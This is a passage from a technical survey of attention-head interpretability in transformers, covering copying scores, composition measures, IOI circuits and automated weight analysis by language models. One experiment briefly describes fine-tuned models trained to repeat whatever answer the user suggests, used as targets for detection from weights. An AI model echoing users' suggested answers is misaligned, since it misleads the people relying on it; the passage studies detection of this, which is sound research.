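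The weights still don't determine the whole map, because the rescaling step divides by a total that depends on every token in the text. For a head with a wide kernel, many tokens contribute to this total, so it changes little between ordinary texts, and measuring it once on a sample text gives a good approximation. For a head with a narrow kernel, a few tokens dominate the total, and a single sample is much less reliable. Heads 0.0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.10 have similar wide kernels, and an analyst can combine them into one weighted summary of the preceding text. Following that summary into the first feed-forward network identifies units that respond to a text's general character, including one that distinguishes British from American spelling.

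### Heads that a fixed pattern can replace

If a head's attention map depends only on the distance between positions, a fixed pattern should be able to replace its queries and keys. In *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, Thornton (2026) looks for such heads using attention maps averaged over a few texts, not the weights. Thornton makes each average map A symmetric and computes the commutator PA − AP, where P is a matrix that shifts every position by a fixed number of places and wraps around at the end. The commutator is zero for every such shift when each entry of A depends only on the wrapped-around distance between its two positions. Thornton averages the commutator's size over all shifts and divides by the value for a random matrix. Thornton also runs variants that shift positions only within blocks, and takes each head's lowest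 score.

In GPT-2 small, seven heads score below 0.5 and count as positional, 124 score above 0.9 and count as content heads, and 13 fall in between. The positional heads include head 4.11, whose map Vig and Belinkov had found to be nearly the same on every text. Two of the seven score just under 0.5 and no longer count as positional when Thornton uses other sample texts.

Thornton replaced each positional head's attention map with a fixed pattern that has one value for each distance between tokens. Replacing the maps of the six clearest heads raised perplexity by 0.3 percent, and replacing all seven raised it by 2.5 percent. In the newer Gemma 2 2B, the same replacement left perplexity essentially unchanged when applied to ten positional heads but raised it by 12.8 percent when applied to ten content heads.

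In a control experiment that also bears on the dispute about explanation, Thornton replaced the attention maps of seven content heads in GPT-2 small with uniform ones, and perplexity rose by 89 percent. Replacing them with each head's own average map lowered perplexity by 0.2 percent. So the maps of these heads do affect predictions, but their variation from text to text hardly mattered on the six evaluation texts. The average maps probably consist largely of attention to the first token. If so, uniform attention would do damage by removing this attention sink.

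Content heads can therefore also work without text-specific maps, at least when only a few are replaced at a time. Positional heads can use a simpler substitute, which for a text of 64 tokens is 64 numbers instead of a full table of pairs. Four of the seven, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, are in the first layer, where an analyst could compute their positional kernels and check them against Thornton's patterns. Heads 4.7 and 4.11 are harder to predict because four earlier layers transform the position vectors before these heads read them.

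## What value-output matrices say about a head's effect

An attention map shows where a head attends, but the effect of attending there on the model's prediction depends on the head's OV matrix. An OV matrix is easier to translate into words than a QK matrix, because a head adds its output to the same residual stream that the model eventually converts into token probabilities.

### A table of tokens against tokens

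GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its embedding matrix E has one column of numbers for each token, and its unembedding matrix U turns the final residual stream into one score for each token. The softmax converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. If we ignore everything that happens between the head and the output, a head that gives all its attention to one token changes the logits by one column of the table

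M = U(OV)E.

The column of M for "France", for example, lists how much attending to "France" raises or lowers the logit of each token in the vocabulary. Rotating the residual stream changes all four matrices but not M, so a single entry of M has a fixed meaning, unlike a single entry of the OV matrix.

The attended token's column is the same whichever token attends to it. Elhage and colleagues trace some odd errors in their one-layer attention-only models to this. If a head attending to "keep" raises the logit for "mind" after "in" and for "bay" after "at", it must also raise the logit for "bay" after "in" and for "mind" after "at".

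### The copying score

Nobody can read 2.5 billion entries for every head, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether a head copies, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's own logit. They settled on

copying score = Σλᵢ / Σ|λᵢ|

where the λ's are the eigenvalues of M. The score ranges from −1 to 1. A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted combination of tokens raises its own logits. That combination can be broad: in slightly larger models, some heads copy only the gender, number or tense of a nearby word. The numerator also has a direct meaning, because the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, and the diagonal of M contains each token's effect on itself.

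A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so its score is close to zero. The score also takes little compute, because M has the same nonzero eigenvalues as VEUO, which is only 64 × 64 in GPT-2 small. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 were clearly copying, which matched their impression from reading the largest entries.

A high score doesn't prove that a head is copying. The table shows three heads for a vocabulary of two tokens. In each matrix, the columns represent the attended token and the rows represent the affected token.

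| First row | Second row | Eigenvalues | Effect of attending to the second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 3 and 1 | raises the first token by 1 and itself by 2 |
| 1, 10 | 0, 1 | 1 and 1 | raises the first token by 10 and itself by 1 |
| 3, 2 | −2, −1 | 1 and 1 | raises the first token by 2 and lowers itself by 1 |

All three heads have a copying score of 1, but the first is the only one in which each token raises itself more than it raises the other. Its matrix is normal, meaning that it commutes with its transpose. A normal matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors, and the absolute values of its eigenvalues equal its singular values, so the eigenvalues account for the whole effect. The other two matrices aren't normal, and their largest effects hardly show up in their eigenvalues.

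An analyst can check for this by dividing Σ|λᵢ|² by the squared Frobenius norm of M. The ratio is 1 for a normal matrix and smaller for any other. It is 1 for the first head, 0.02 for the second and 0.11 for the third. Another check, which Elhage and colleagues suggest, is to count how many tokens raise their own logit more than any other token's. Both tokens do so in the first head, but only one does in each of the other two.

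The copying score also can't detect most other functions. A head that maps "France" to "Paris", but not "Paris" to "France", adds an entry off the diagonal and may leave every eigenvalue at zero. A negative score could mean either that a head lowers the probability of tokens it attends to or that it erases information from the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some heads with large negative eigenvalues, which mainly attend to the current token, are erasing information.

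### What lies between a head and the output

The table M is based on the assumptions that a head reads plain token embeddings and that its output goes straight to the unembedding. Both are true in a one-layer attention-only model. In a deeper model, earlier layers have already changed what the head reads, and later layers can transform what it writes.

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) nevertheless extended the method to every weight matrix of a full model, mainly GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads. They argue that all layers share one residual stream, so a vector that can be translated into tokens at the end can also be translated earlier. Algebraically, they insert the embedding matrix and its inverse on either side of each weight matrix. The algebra is valid in any layer, but it doesn't guarantee that the token coordinates mean anything there.

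In practice, they replace the inverse with the transpose of the embedding matrix, because the largest entries obtained with a true inverse represent a vector poorly. The two are equivalent, up to a constant factor, only if token embeddings are spread evenly over all directions of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues found that in larger models the embeddings are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. A head that writes to the remaining dimensions has little effect on the table, even if a later head depends on what it wrote.

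The best evidence for the method comes from comparing models. Dar and colleagues translated the weights of two BERT models, trained from different seeds, into token coordinates and found that each layer of one matched the same layer of the other. They also transferred a film-review classifier from one model to another through their shared vocabulary. In 30 percent of cases, the classifier reached 70 percent accuracy without further training, so the translation preserves some information, but not reliably.

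Before unembedding, layer normalisation divides the whole vector at a position by one number, which rescales a column of M without changing the order of its entries. Dar and colleagues leave out normalisation for this reason. However, the fixed linear part of normalisation can change the order unless the analyst merges it into U. A head's value and output biases matter less because its attention shares add up to 1, so the biases contribute the same vector on every text.

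The feed-forward networks are harder to deal with. A partial solution is to run each token through the first network and use the result in place of its plain embedding. On the output side, an analyst can measure how much of a head's effect reaches the logits directly. If most of it does, as in some late heads, M describes the main effect. For an early head, most of the effect may pass through later layers instead, so M may not describe it.

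### Searching for relations with MAPS

Before 2024, researchers mostly used these tables to check a few heads they had identified by other means. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) turned the tables into a search method called MAPS and applied it to every head in six models: GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two Pythia models and two Llama 3.1 models.

They collected word pairs for 20 relations, such as country and capital, or verb and past tense. A head's score for a relation is the fraction of pairs in which the second word is among the k tokens the head promotes most when it attends to the first. For most relations, k was 10, or 25 in the Llama models because of their larger vocabulary. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15 percent, a threshold they chose partly by comparing the heads with randomly initialised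 ones.

A first test compared these scores with actual head outputs on short prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation across heads was 0.85 for capitals and 0.95 for copying names, but only 0.45 for matching a work to its location. For a word's last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could attend normally. This test confirms that a head treats a word in context much as it treats the plain embedding. It doesn't test the output side, because the head's actual output went through the same unembedding matrix.

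Removing heads does test the output side. Elhelo and Geva removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation, up to 150 in Pythia 12B, and compared the damage to that caused by removing the same number of random heads. They also measured the effect on tasks that need other relations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Relation | Intact model | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after removing relation heads |
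|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97 | 0 | 95 | 89, 90 |
| Year to following year | 92 | 0 | 87 | 83, 79 |
| Copying names | 100 | 24 | 100 | 90, 92 |
| Word to first letter | 91 | 34 | 87 | 91, 74 |
| Adjective to comparative | 91 | 20 | 82 | 92, 63 |

The random heads came from the whole model, while relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers, so the two groups differ in layer as well as score. The results on other tasks are therefore a better control. They are convincing for capitals, where removing the relation heads left other tasks intact, but weaker for comparatives, possibly because "fast" and "faster" have similar embeddings, so a head that only copies could also score well on this relation. In the Llama models, the damage was often smaller but still exceeded both controls for 9 of 11 relations.

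MAPS correctly classified the known name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. It also found 25 other heads whose weights score as copying or suppressing names, or as mapping countries to capitals. These heads may perform those operations on other texts, or not at all, because the weights only show what a head would do if it attended to a name. In the Llama models, heads that share keys and values often implement the same relations, partly because of the architecture.

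### The negative diagonal of head 10.7

Wang and colleagues' study of the IOI task had identified two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the probability of the correct name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained why a model might have such a head. When earlier layers predict that a word already in the text will come next, head 10.7 attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it counteracts the prediction that "love" will be repeated, which leaves more probability for "war".

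When M is computed with the first feed-forward network included, it shows that the head tends to suppress the tokens it attends to. For 84.7 percent of tokens, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column, compared with 0.02 percent expected by chance. On ordinary web text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78 percent of cases. M therefore predicts the head's real behaviour fairly well, partly because most of the head's effect on the model's loss goes directly to the logits.

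The QK matrix can also be interpreted in terms of tokens here, because the query contains a prediction. McDougall and colleagues used each token's unembedding vector as the query and the processed embeddings as keys. For 95.7 percent of tokens, the highest score went to the same token. A head that matched any similar vectors could also produce this result, so they repeated the test with processed embeddings as both queries and keys, and the match was much weaker. Head 10.7 therefore attends to tokens the model is about to predict, rather than to repetitions of the current token.

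To see how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything except its negative effect on each attended token, and kept that only for the 5 percent of tokens in the text that the model most strongly predicted. The reduced head preserved 76.9 percent of the original's effect, measured by how far the model's output probabilities shifted. Choosing the 5 percent required running the model, so this figure doesn't come from the weights alone.

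The explanation also predicted the outcome of a later dispute. Other researchers had found heads, including 10.7, that favour a true answer over a false one in the prompt, and some interpreted them as suppressing falsehoods. But a negative diagonal lowers the score of whatever token the head attends to, whether it is true or false. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both interpretations on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is".

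When Campregher and colleagues multiplied the attention from GPT-2's heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the false word in the prompt by 10, the number of true answers rose from 412 to 5,274. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers mostly left the false answers in place. The two heads suppress copying in general, not just of false words. When the prompt contained the true word instead, strengthening them led GPT-2 to repeat it less than 70 percent of the time, and the same happened in Pythia 6.9B with its corresponding heads.

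Heads of this kind also appear in models other than GPT-2. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identifies one in each of three models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. It selects these heads by replacing each head's output with an average, not by examining their weights. At the end of the prompt, they direct between 34 and 93 percent of their attention to the second occurrence of the repeated name.

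### Word groups in singular vectors

MAPS can only find relations that someone has thought to look for. In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black proposed a more open-ended method, which Campregher and colleagues describe and apply. It splits an OV matrix into its singular directions and lists the tokens closest to each output direction. In many heads, the tokens in each list seem to share a theme, such as places or food, while lists from early layers more often contain punctuation or have no clear theme.

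People easily find themes in word lists, and there are several ways to choose the words. A singular vector and its negative are equally valid, so each direction gives two lists. If two singular values are nearly equal, their directions are almost arbitrary, because rotating them into each other barely changes the matrix. Elhelo and Geva compared two other ways of picking word pairs in GPT-2 xl. One takes the largest table entries, and the other starts from the tokens whose vectors the head amplifies most. On average, the two selections shared only 1 percent of their pairs.

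The theme of the words associated with a head's singular vectors can also fail to match what the head does. In Pythia 6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found that head 20.18 favours true answers about places and languages, and the words associated with its singular vectors are places and languages. Head 21.7 affects answers to questions about organisations, but its associated words relate to food, clothing and hobbies. The researchers regard the results as support for specialised heads, but head 21.7 is closer to a counterexample to the idea that a head's word lists show its role.

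Elhelo and Geva used GPT-4o to look for patterns in 2,224 heads from GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. For each head, they gave it the 30 most amplified tokens with five outputs each, and it could answer that there was no pattern. It found one in 62 percent of heads, such as "day" leading to "month" and "month" to "year". The share was 60 to 96 percent in middle and upper layers and 20 to 60 percent in the earliest and last ones. In 80 percent of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern was present. GPT-4o is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human reader, but human readers can also see patterns in noise. Running the same procedure on randomly initialised heads would provide a baseline for the 62 percent.

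The most extensive recent test uses CLIP, a type of model whose image encoder and text encoder place pictures and their captions close together in a shared space. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) studies the 64 heads in the last four layers of one CLIP image encoder. These heads have 4,096 singular directions in total, and the paper describes each output direction as a sum of a few phrases from a dictionary of 1.35 million. The five strongest directions of one head all concern colours, and the first combines "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds".

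A language model rated these descriptions as coherent, but partly because Gentile and colleagues chose the phrases with an algorithm that favours ones similar to those already selected. They also ran a better test, which checked whether the descriptions capture what the model uses. When they replaced the last layer's singular vectors with vectors rebuilt from the phrases, accuracy on four image-classification datasets hardly fell.

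In a model that had to classify birds shown in unusual habitats, removing directions described as backgrounds or locations raised accuracy on the hardest group of images from 47.9 to 70.6 percent. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1 percent. Other edits had much smaller effects. Suppressing directions described as unsafe content raised the rate at which unsafe captions retrieved the matching safe image only from 29.3 to 29.5 percent.

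Gentile and colleagues call the method data-free, but it aligns images with text using an average image vector computed from a large collection of pictures. Heads devoted to colours or locations also appear in the other CLIP models they examined, which differ in size and design. The descriptions fit the singular vectors less well in earlier layers, even among the last four. One likely reason, as in language models, is that the final projection translates the residual stream as it is after the last layer, while earlier heads write to it before later layers have changed it.

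## Connections between heads, checked against known circuits

Translating an OV matrix into tokens shows a head's direct effect on the model's output, but later heads can also read what that head writes. Multiplying the matrices of two heads measures how strongly the first could affect the second. Researchers have mostly checked these measurements against the IOI circuit, where experiments have established which heads work together.

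### Query, key and value composition

Suppose a previous-token head attends only to the preceding position. It then adds OV₁xⱼ₋₁ to the vector at position j, where OV₁ is its OV matrix. A head in the next layer, with QK matrix QK₂, reads xⱼ + OV₁xⱼ₋₁ at each position. Leaving out layer normalisation and the division by 8, its score of position i on position j is the sum of four terms:

- xᵢᵀ QK₂ xⱼ compares the two tokens themselves.
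- xᵢᵀ QK₂ OV₁ xⱼ₋₁ compares the attending token with the token before the attended one.
- xᵢ₋₁ᵀ OV₁ᵀ QK₂ xⱼ compares the token before the attending one with the attended token.
- xᵢ₋₁ᵀ OV₁ᵀ QK₂ OV₁ xⱼ₋₁ compares the two preceding tokens.

An induction head depends on the term xᵢᵀ QK₂ OV₁ xⱼ₋₁. In "A B … A", let i be the position of the later A and j the position of B. The token at j−1 is the earlier A, so this term compares the two A's. If QK₂ OV₁ gives matching tokens a high score, the head attends to B. This is key composition, because the earlier head's output enters through the later head's keys. In query and value composition, it enters through the later head's queries and values, respectively.

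| Composition | What it changes in the later head | Product of matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Query | where it attends | QK₂ᵀ OV₁ |
| Key | where it attends | QK₂ OV₁ |
| Value | what it moves | OV₂ OV₁ |

In value composition, the two heads act like one head whose attention map is the product of their maps. Elhage and colleagues call this combination a virtual attention head and found that virtual heads mattered little in their small two-layer models.

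They also checked the explanation of induction heads by computing the eigenvalues of the key-composition product, expressed in terms of tokens. For every induction head in their two-layer model, these eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive, as they must be for the head to match a token with itself. The check isn't circular, even though they first noticed these heads by their strong key composition, because strong composition could equally have had negative eigenvalues.

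### The Composition Score

Elhage and colleagues measure the strength of a connection with a ratio now known as the Composition Score (CS). For key composition, it is

CS = ‖QK₂ OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ ‖OV₁‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The other two kinds use their own products from the table. The score lies between 0 and 1, and Elhage and colleagues subtract the value they get for random matrices of the same shape.

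In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) rewrite the square of the score as

CS² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢ·uⱼ)²

where the u's are the directions the earlier head writes to and the v's are the directions the later head reads from. The weights a and b are each direction's share of its matrix's total squared singular values. For random directions in GPT-2 small, each squared dot product averages 1/768, so CS² also averages 1/768 whatever the singular values are. This gives a baseline of about 0.036 for CS.

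The score's main weakness is that directions with large singular values dominate it. Suppose the strongest direction in each head's matrix accounts for half of the matrix's squared norm. If these two directions coincide and all others are orthogonal, CS is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. If each matrix instead has 64 equal singular values and all 64 directions coincide, CS is √(64 × 1/64²) = 0.125, a quarter of the score for one strong shared direction.

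Yamagiwa and colleagues found other signs that the score depends on scale. In GPT-2 small, the norms of OV matrices grow from layer to layer, and the value-composition score tends to fall as the norms in its denominator rise (rank correlation −0.39). Merging layer normalisation into the weights, which doesn't affect the model's output, also changes the scores substantially.

### The Projection Kernel

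Yamagiwa and colleagues propose ignoring the singular values and comparing only the subspaces that heads write to and read from, each of which has 64 dimensions in GPT-2 small.

Principal angles describe how two such subspaces lie relative to each other. The first, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors orthogonal to the first pair, and so on up to θ₆₄. The Projection Kernel (PK) is

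PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄.

PK is 64 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal. If they share exactly ten dimensions and are otherwise orthogonal, it is 10. If the columns of U and U′ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, PK equals ‖UᵀU′‖², so an analyst can compute it without finding the angles. When all the singular values are equal, PK is proportional to the square of the Composition Score.

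The random baseline is simple to derive. A unit vector's squared projection onto a random 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space averages 64/768, or 1/12. Adding this up over the 64 basis vectors of the other subspace gives

64 × 64/768 ≈ 5.3.

Yamagiwa and colleagues' formula for the variance gives a standard deviation of about 0.11, so a PK of 6 would be very unlikely by chance. But they warn against using this as a strict significance test, because the trained values spread more widely than the formula predicts even for pairings that should have no connection. One such pairing compares the subspace an earlier head's values read from with the subspace a later head writes to. Of all the pairings, this one comes closest to the random distribution, which makes sense because no information passes between the two.

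PK is also practical for RoPE models. RoPE's rotation between Q and K gives a different QK matrix at each distance but doesn't change the subspaces that queries and keys read from, so one PK value holds for all distances. However, PK counts a direction the head barely uses as much as its strongest one. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two heads' matrices changes CS, which Yamagiwa and colleagues also count against it, but this generally changes PK too unless the inserted matrix is a rotation.

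### How activation patching found the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit came from experiments on the running model, so it is a largely independent check on measurements made from weights. Wang and colleagues used activation patching, which has three basic steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt with altered names and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original prompt, but replace one head's output with the stored one.
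3. Measure how much the model's preference for the right name over the repeated one changes.

A large change shows that the head carries information about the names, but not where that information goes. To find out, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which isolates what one head passes to another. They worked backwards from the output, first to the name movers, then to the S-inhibition heads, then to the heads that detect the repeated name.

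Patching finds only what matters for this kind of sentence, and its results depend on the choice of altered prompts. If the original and altered prompts share some information, replacing a head that carries it changes nothing.

### Agreement with the circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Across all of them, PK and CS have rank correlations of 0.89 for query connections, 0.84 for key connections and 0.87 for value connections. Among pairs in the top 3 percent by either measure, the correlations fall to −0.25, −0.11 and 0.19. Part of this drop comes from leaving out the pairs that score low on both measures, which lowers the correlation. But many of the pairs that rank highly only by CS have a small PK, so the two measures do differ on which connections are strongest.

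PK's strongest connections fit the IOI circuit better than CS's do. PK's top 20 query connections include those from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6 and to two backup name movers, 10.1 and 10.6, which take over when the main name movers fail. Its top 20 key connections include those from previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 to induction heads. CS also finds connections from previous-token heads to induction heads, but fewer, and its top 20 lists include many early heads with no known role.

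Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all pairs of heads by each measure and tested whether heads with a known role came first. The 36 heads they counted as having a known role were those in the IOI circuit, with one replacement, and others with high previous-token or induction scores. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over query, key and value connections. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one about 0.25 in GPT-2 small, because 36 of its 144 heads count as correct.

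| Measure | GPT-2 small | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Composition Score | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Composition Score from single factors | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The last row uses single matrices, such as Q and O, instead of the full QK and OV matrices, so its results depend on a head's arbitrary internal coordinates. PK has the best average in all three models but is not the best for every type of connection. For value connections in GPT-2 small, two general measures of matrix similarity score 0.41 and 0.43, while PK scores 0.29.

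The test checks only whether both heads belong to the IOI circuit, so a pair counts in a measure's favour even if patching found no link between them. Some connections that patching did find have a low PK, including those from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of an S-inhibition head. They are not among the 30 strongest of their kind.

Using one task as the standard also penalises a measure for finding real connections that other tasks use. The 108 heads without a label count as errors, although many of them must work together on those tasks. The labels give each head a single role, although head 10.7, which is labelled as suppressing names, also has a high induction score. The results support using PK to find heads relevant to the IOI task, but choosing between the measures in general would require circuits for several unrelated tasks. Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest two tasks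 with published circuits: comparing numbers and completing the documentation of Python functions.

### Head 4.7 as a hub

Head 4.7 has no role in the IOI circuit but stands out in the diagrams. Its values read from directions that many earlier heads write to, and the keys of many later heads read from directions it writes to. Yamagiwa and colleagues examined its attention map and call it an identity head because each token attends mainly to itself. This fits Thornton's finding that a fixed pattern can replace the head's attention map.

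A head that attends to its own position moves no information between tokens. It applies its OV matrix to the vector at that position, so it could transform earlier heads' outputs into a form that later heads can read. But later heads can also read those outputs directly from the residual stream, and overlapping subspaces can't show which route matters. Removing the head and measuring the effect on later heads would help to show this. BLOOM-560M also has identity heads whose subspaces overlap with those of many other heads.

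### Channels with only a few dimensions

Scores for whole heads can miss a connection that uses only one or two of a head's 64 dimensions. If two subspaces share one direction and are otherwise randomly placed, PK rises only from about 5.3 to 6.2, out of a maximum of 64. This may be why some known IOI connections score low.

Yamagiwa and colleagues report that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) broke QK and OV matrices into singular directions and found that heads in different layers can communicate through a few of them. These low-rank channels made it possible to study a single message between two heads separately from everything else the heads share. Other researchers have since trained masks that pick out the singular directions a task needs.

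*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, by Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), applies the idea to one prompt at a time. Their method, ACC++, starts from the SVD of a head's QK matrix, which splits the score into one term for each pair of singular directions:

score = (xᵢ·u₁) σ₁ (v₁·xⱼ) + (xᵢ·u₂) σ₂ (v₂·xⱼ) + …

The vector xᵢ is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote at position i. Each term therefore splits further into contributions, each from one component along one direction, and the contributions from all the terms add up exactly to the score. ACC++ ranks the contributions by their estimated effect on the attention share after the softmax. It then removes them in that order until the share drops below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that made the head attend there.

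The method does the same on the key side. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer and repeats the procedure for each earlier head that sent a signal. It runs the model only once and needs no altered prompts. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the average circuit has 154 connections, compared with 639 for its predecessor. Most signals use a single singular direction, which supports the idea of low-rank channels.

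Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe the text that activates each signal, then tested in a second judgement whether the description was enough to tell such text from random text. It was enough for 63 percent of signals in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma 2 2B. The test is lenient, because a vague description can pass if it fits strongly activating text somewhat better than random text.

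The circuits explain why heads attend where they do, but they don't necessarily explain the model's answer. ACC++ selects signals by their effect on attention, although removing them often affected performance on the IOI task too. It can identify a feed-forward network as the source of a signal, but it doesn't trace what caused the network to produce that signal.

### One task, several circuits

Tracing each prompt separately lets researchers test whether the IOI task has a single circuit. Franco and colleagues used prompts with 15 wordings and two name orders. The correct name comes second in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" and first in "Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". They compared circuits by the proportion of connections the circuits shared, counting two connections as the same only if they used the same singular direction.

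GPT-2 small's circuits fall into two clear groups, one for each order of names, and wording makes little difference. Pythia-160M's circuits form many smaller groups based on wording. The models differ in this way even though both are small and were trained on the same kind of objective.

Name mover 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2's groups but receives different signals in each. When the correct name comes second, four heads mark it with a signal automatically described as the "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover attends to the marked name. This can't work when the correct name comes first, and the name mover then receives more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

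This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' result, because their circuit lists heads whose roles hold on average over many sentences. Many heads and signals recur in both groups, but a head in the circuit can still receive different signals in different sentences. If a weight-based measure finds a connection between two heads that patching missed, the connection may matter only for certain sentences, and patching results averaged over both orders could understate it.

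Franco and colleagues traced the IOI task in the multilingual model mGPT, using English, Spanish, French and Portuguese sentences. The circuits again grouped first by the order of names and then by language. The model used the same heads for all four languages, but some signals between those heads were specific to one language. Circuits differed more between more distantly related languages (correlations of 0.83 and 0.88 with two measures of linguistic distance), although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

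### Can language models find induction heads from weights?

Calculating composition scores is routine enough that a language model might do it unaided. Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the copying heads of small language models by multiplying their weight matrices. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) says that Takehi's team never mentioned Elhage and colleagues' method to GPT-6 Astra.

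Kundu (2026) ran a more controlled test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Same Fix, Different Weights*. Kundu trained three transformers, each with four layers of six heads, to predict the next character in Python code, romanised Japanese or English. Claude received only the weights of the four layers, without the embedding or unembedding matrices. It could analyse the weights in Python but wasn't allowed to run the network. Kundu prompted Claude to find the induction and previous-token heads without suggesting how.

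Kundu established the right answers by running the full models on repeated random characters. Each model had one head with an induction score above 0.3, and Claude's answer included that head in all 15 runs, five for each model. In every run, Claude computed composition scores, compared them with random matrices and used the term "K-composition". For the Japanese model, it named only the right head in all five runs. For the Python model, it also named three other heads in the last layer, so including the right one is weaker evidence there.

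Claude did worse on previous-token heads. It missed the strongest one in the Python model, head 2.0, because it assumed that such heads must be in the first layer. Although it could identify the mechanism, it could not tell what text the mechanism works on, and guessed that all three models had been trained on English.

These results show that the weights alone are enough to find induction heads in small models with feed-forward networks, and that an analyst can automate the search. The 15 runs cost about $21. The results are weaker evidence that Claude rediscovered the mechanism, because the prompt named the kinds of head to look for and Claude has almost certainly read about induction heads in training. The 15 runs also covered only three models, so they aren't independent tests.

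Another of Kundu's experiments used three pairs of fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M models. In each pair, one model had learned to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Claude identified that model from the weights in all six runs, two per pair, by using OV matrices to check which model's late heads copied answer labels more strongly. However, the heads it named failed Kundu's test of whether they attended much more to the user's suggestion in that model than in the other. When Claude could also view attention maps, it named different heads, and all of them passed.

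Being able to run code probably matters for such results. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text, with no way to run code. Claude did accurate calculations on the first and last layers but showed no sign of tracing how the layers between them connect. It guessed familiar datasets instead, and identified fast-food classifiers as trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of animal and vehicle pictures. These networks have no attention heads, so the comparison is indirect. But finding key composition requires multiplying matrices from different layers, and in Kundu's experiment Claude could do that in Python.

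## Repeated training runs and training checkpoints

Released models differ in size, training data, optimiser and positional scheme, so any of these could explain why a pattern appears in one model and not in another. Training the same architecture several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, removes these differences and tests more directly whether a pattern is reproducible. It is also the easiest such test to pass. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that if findings about a model's mechanisms generalise at all, they should at least generalise between seeds.

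### Matching heads between runs

Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small attends to the previous token, but head 4.11 of a retrained GPT-2 small may do something else. The 12 heads in a layer can be put in any of about 479 million orders without changing what the layer computes, because their outputs are added together. Comparing heads by number can therefore show differences even between two models that compute the same function.

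Comparing the weights entry by entry also fails, because each run can use its own coordinates for the residual stream. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that two seeds learn the same features only up to a rotation that maps one set of feature directions onto the other. It predicts that activation measurements will agree across seeds after such a rotation, while the parameters will look different.

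Researchers can compare how heads behave across runs, as well as comparing summaries that rotation does not change. Attention maps are convenient for comparing behaviour because their rows and columns correspond to tokens, which are the same in every run.

Trott lists five ways components of two models could correspond: what they do, when they form, where they are in the model, how they connect to other components, and what region of weight space they occupy. Two models can match in some of these ways but not others.

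### Stability across 1,210 models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 configurations of GPT-like models in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. Two were versions of GPT-2 small, with five runs each on 9 billion tokens. The other 24 had 2, 4 or 8 layers, with 50 runs each on 2 billion tokens. These smaller models had 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward networks, and were trained with either the Adam optimiser or AdamW, which adds weight decay.

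The stability of a head measures how closely the other runs reproduce its attention maps:

1. Run two of the models on 100 short prompts. For each prompt, compute the cosine between the head's attention map and the map of every head in the same layer of the other model, treating each map as one long vector.
2. Average the cosines over the prompts and keep the best-matching head's value.
3. Repeat this for all the other runs and average the results.

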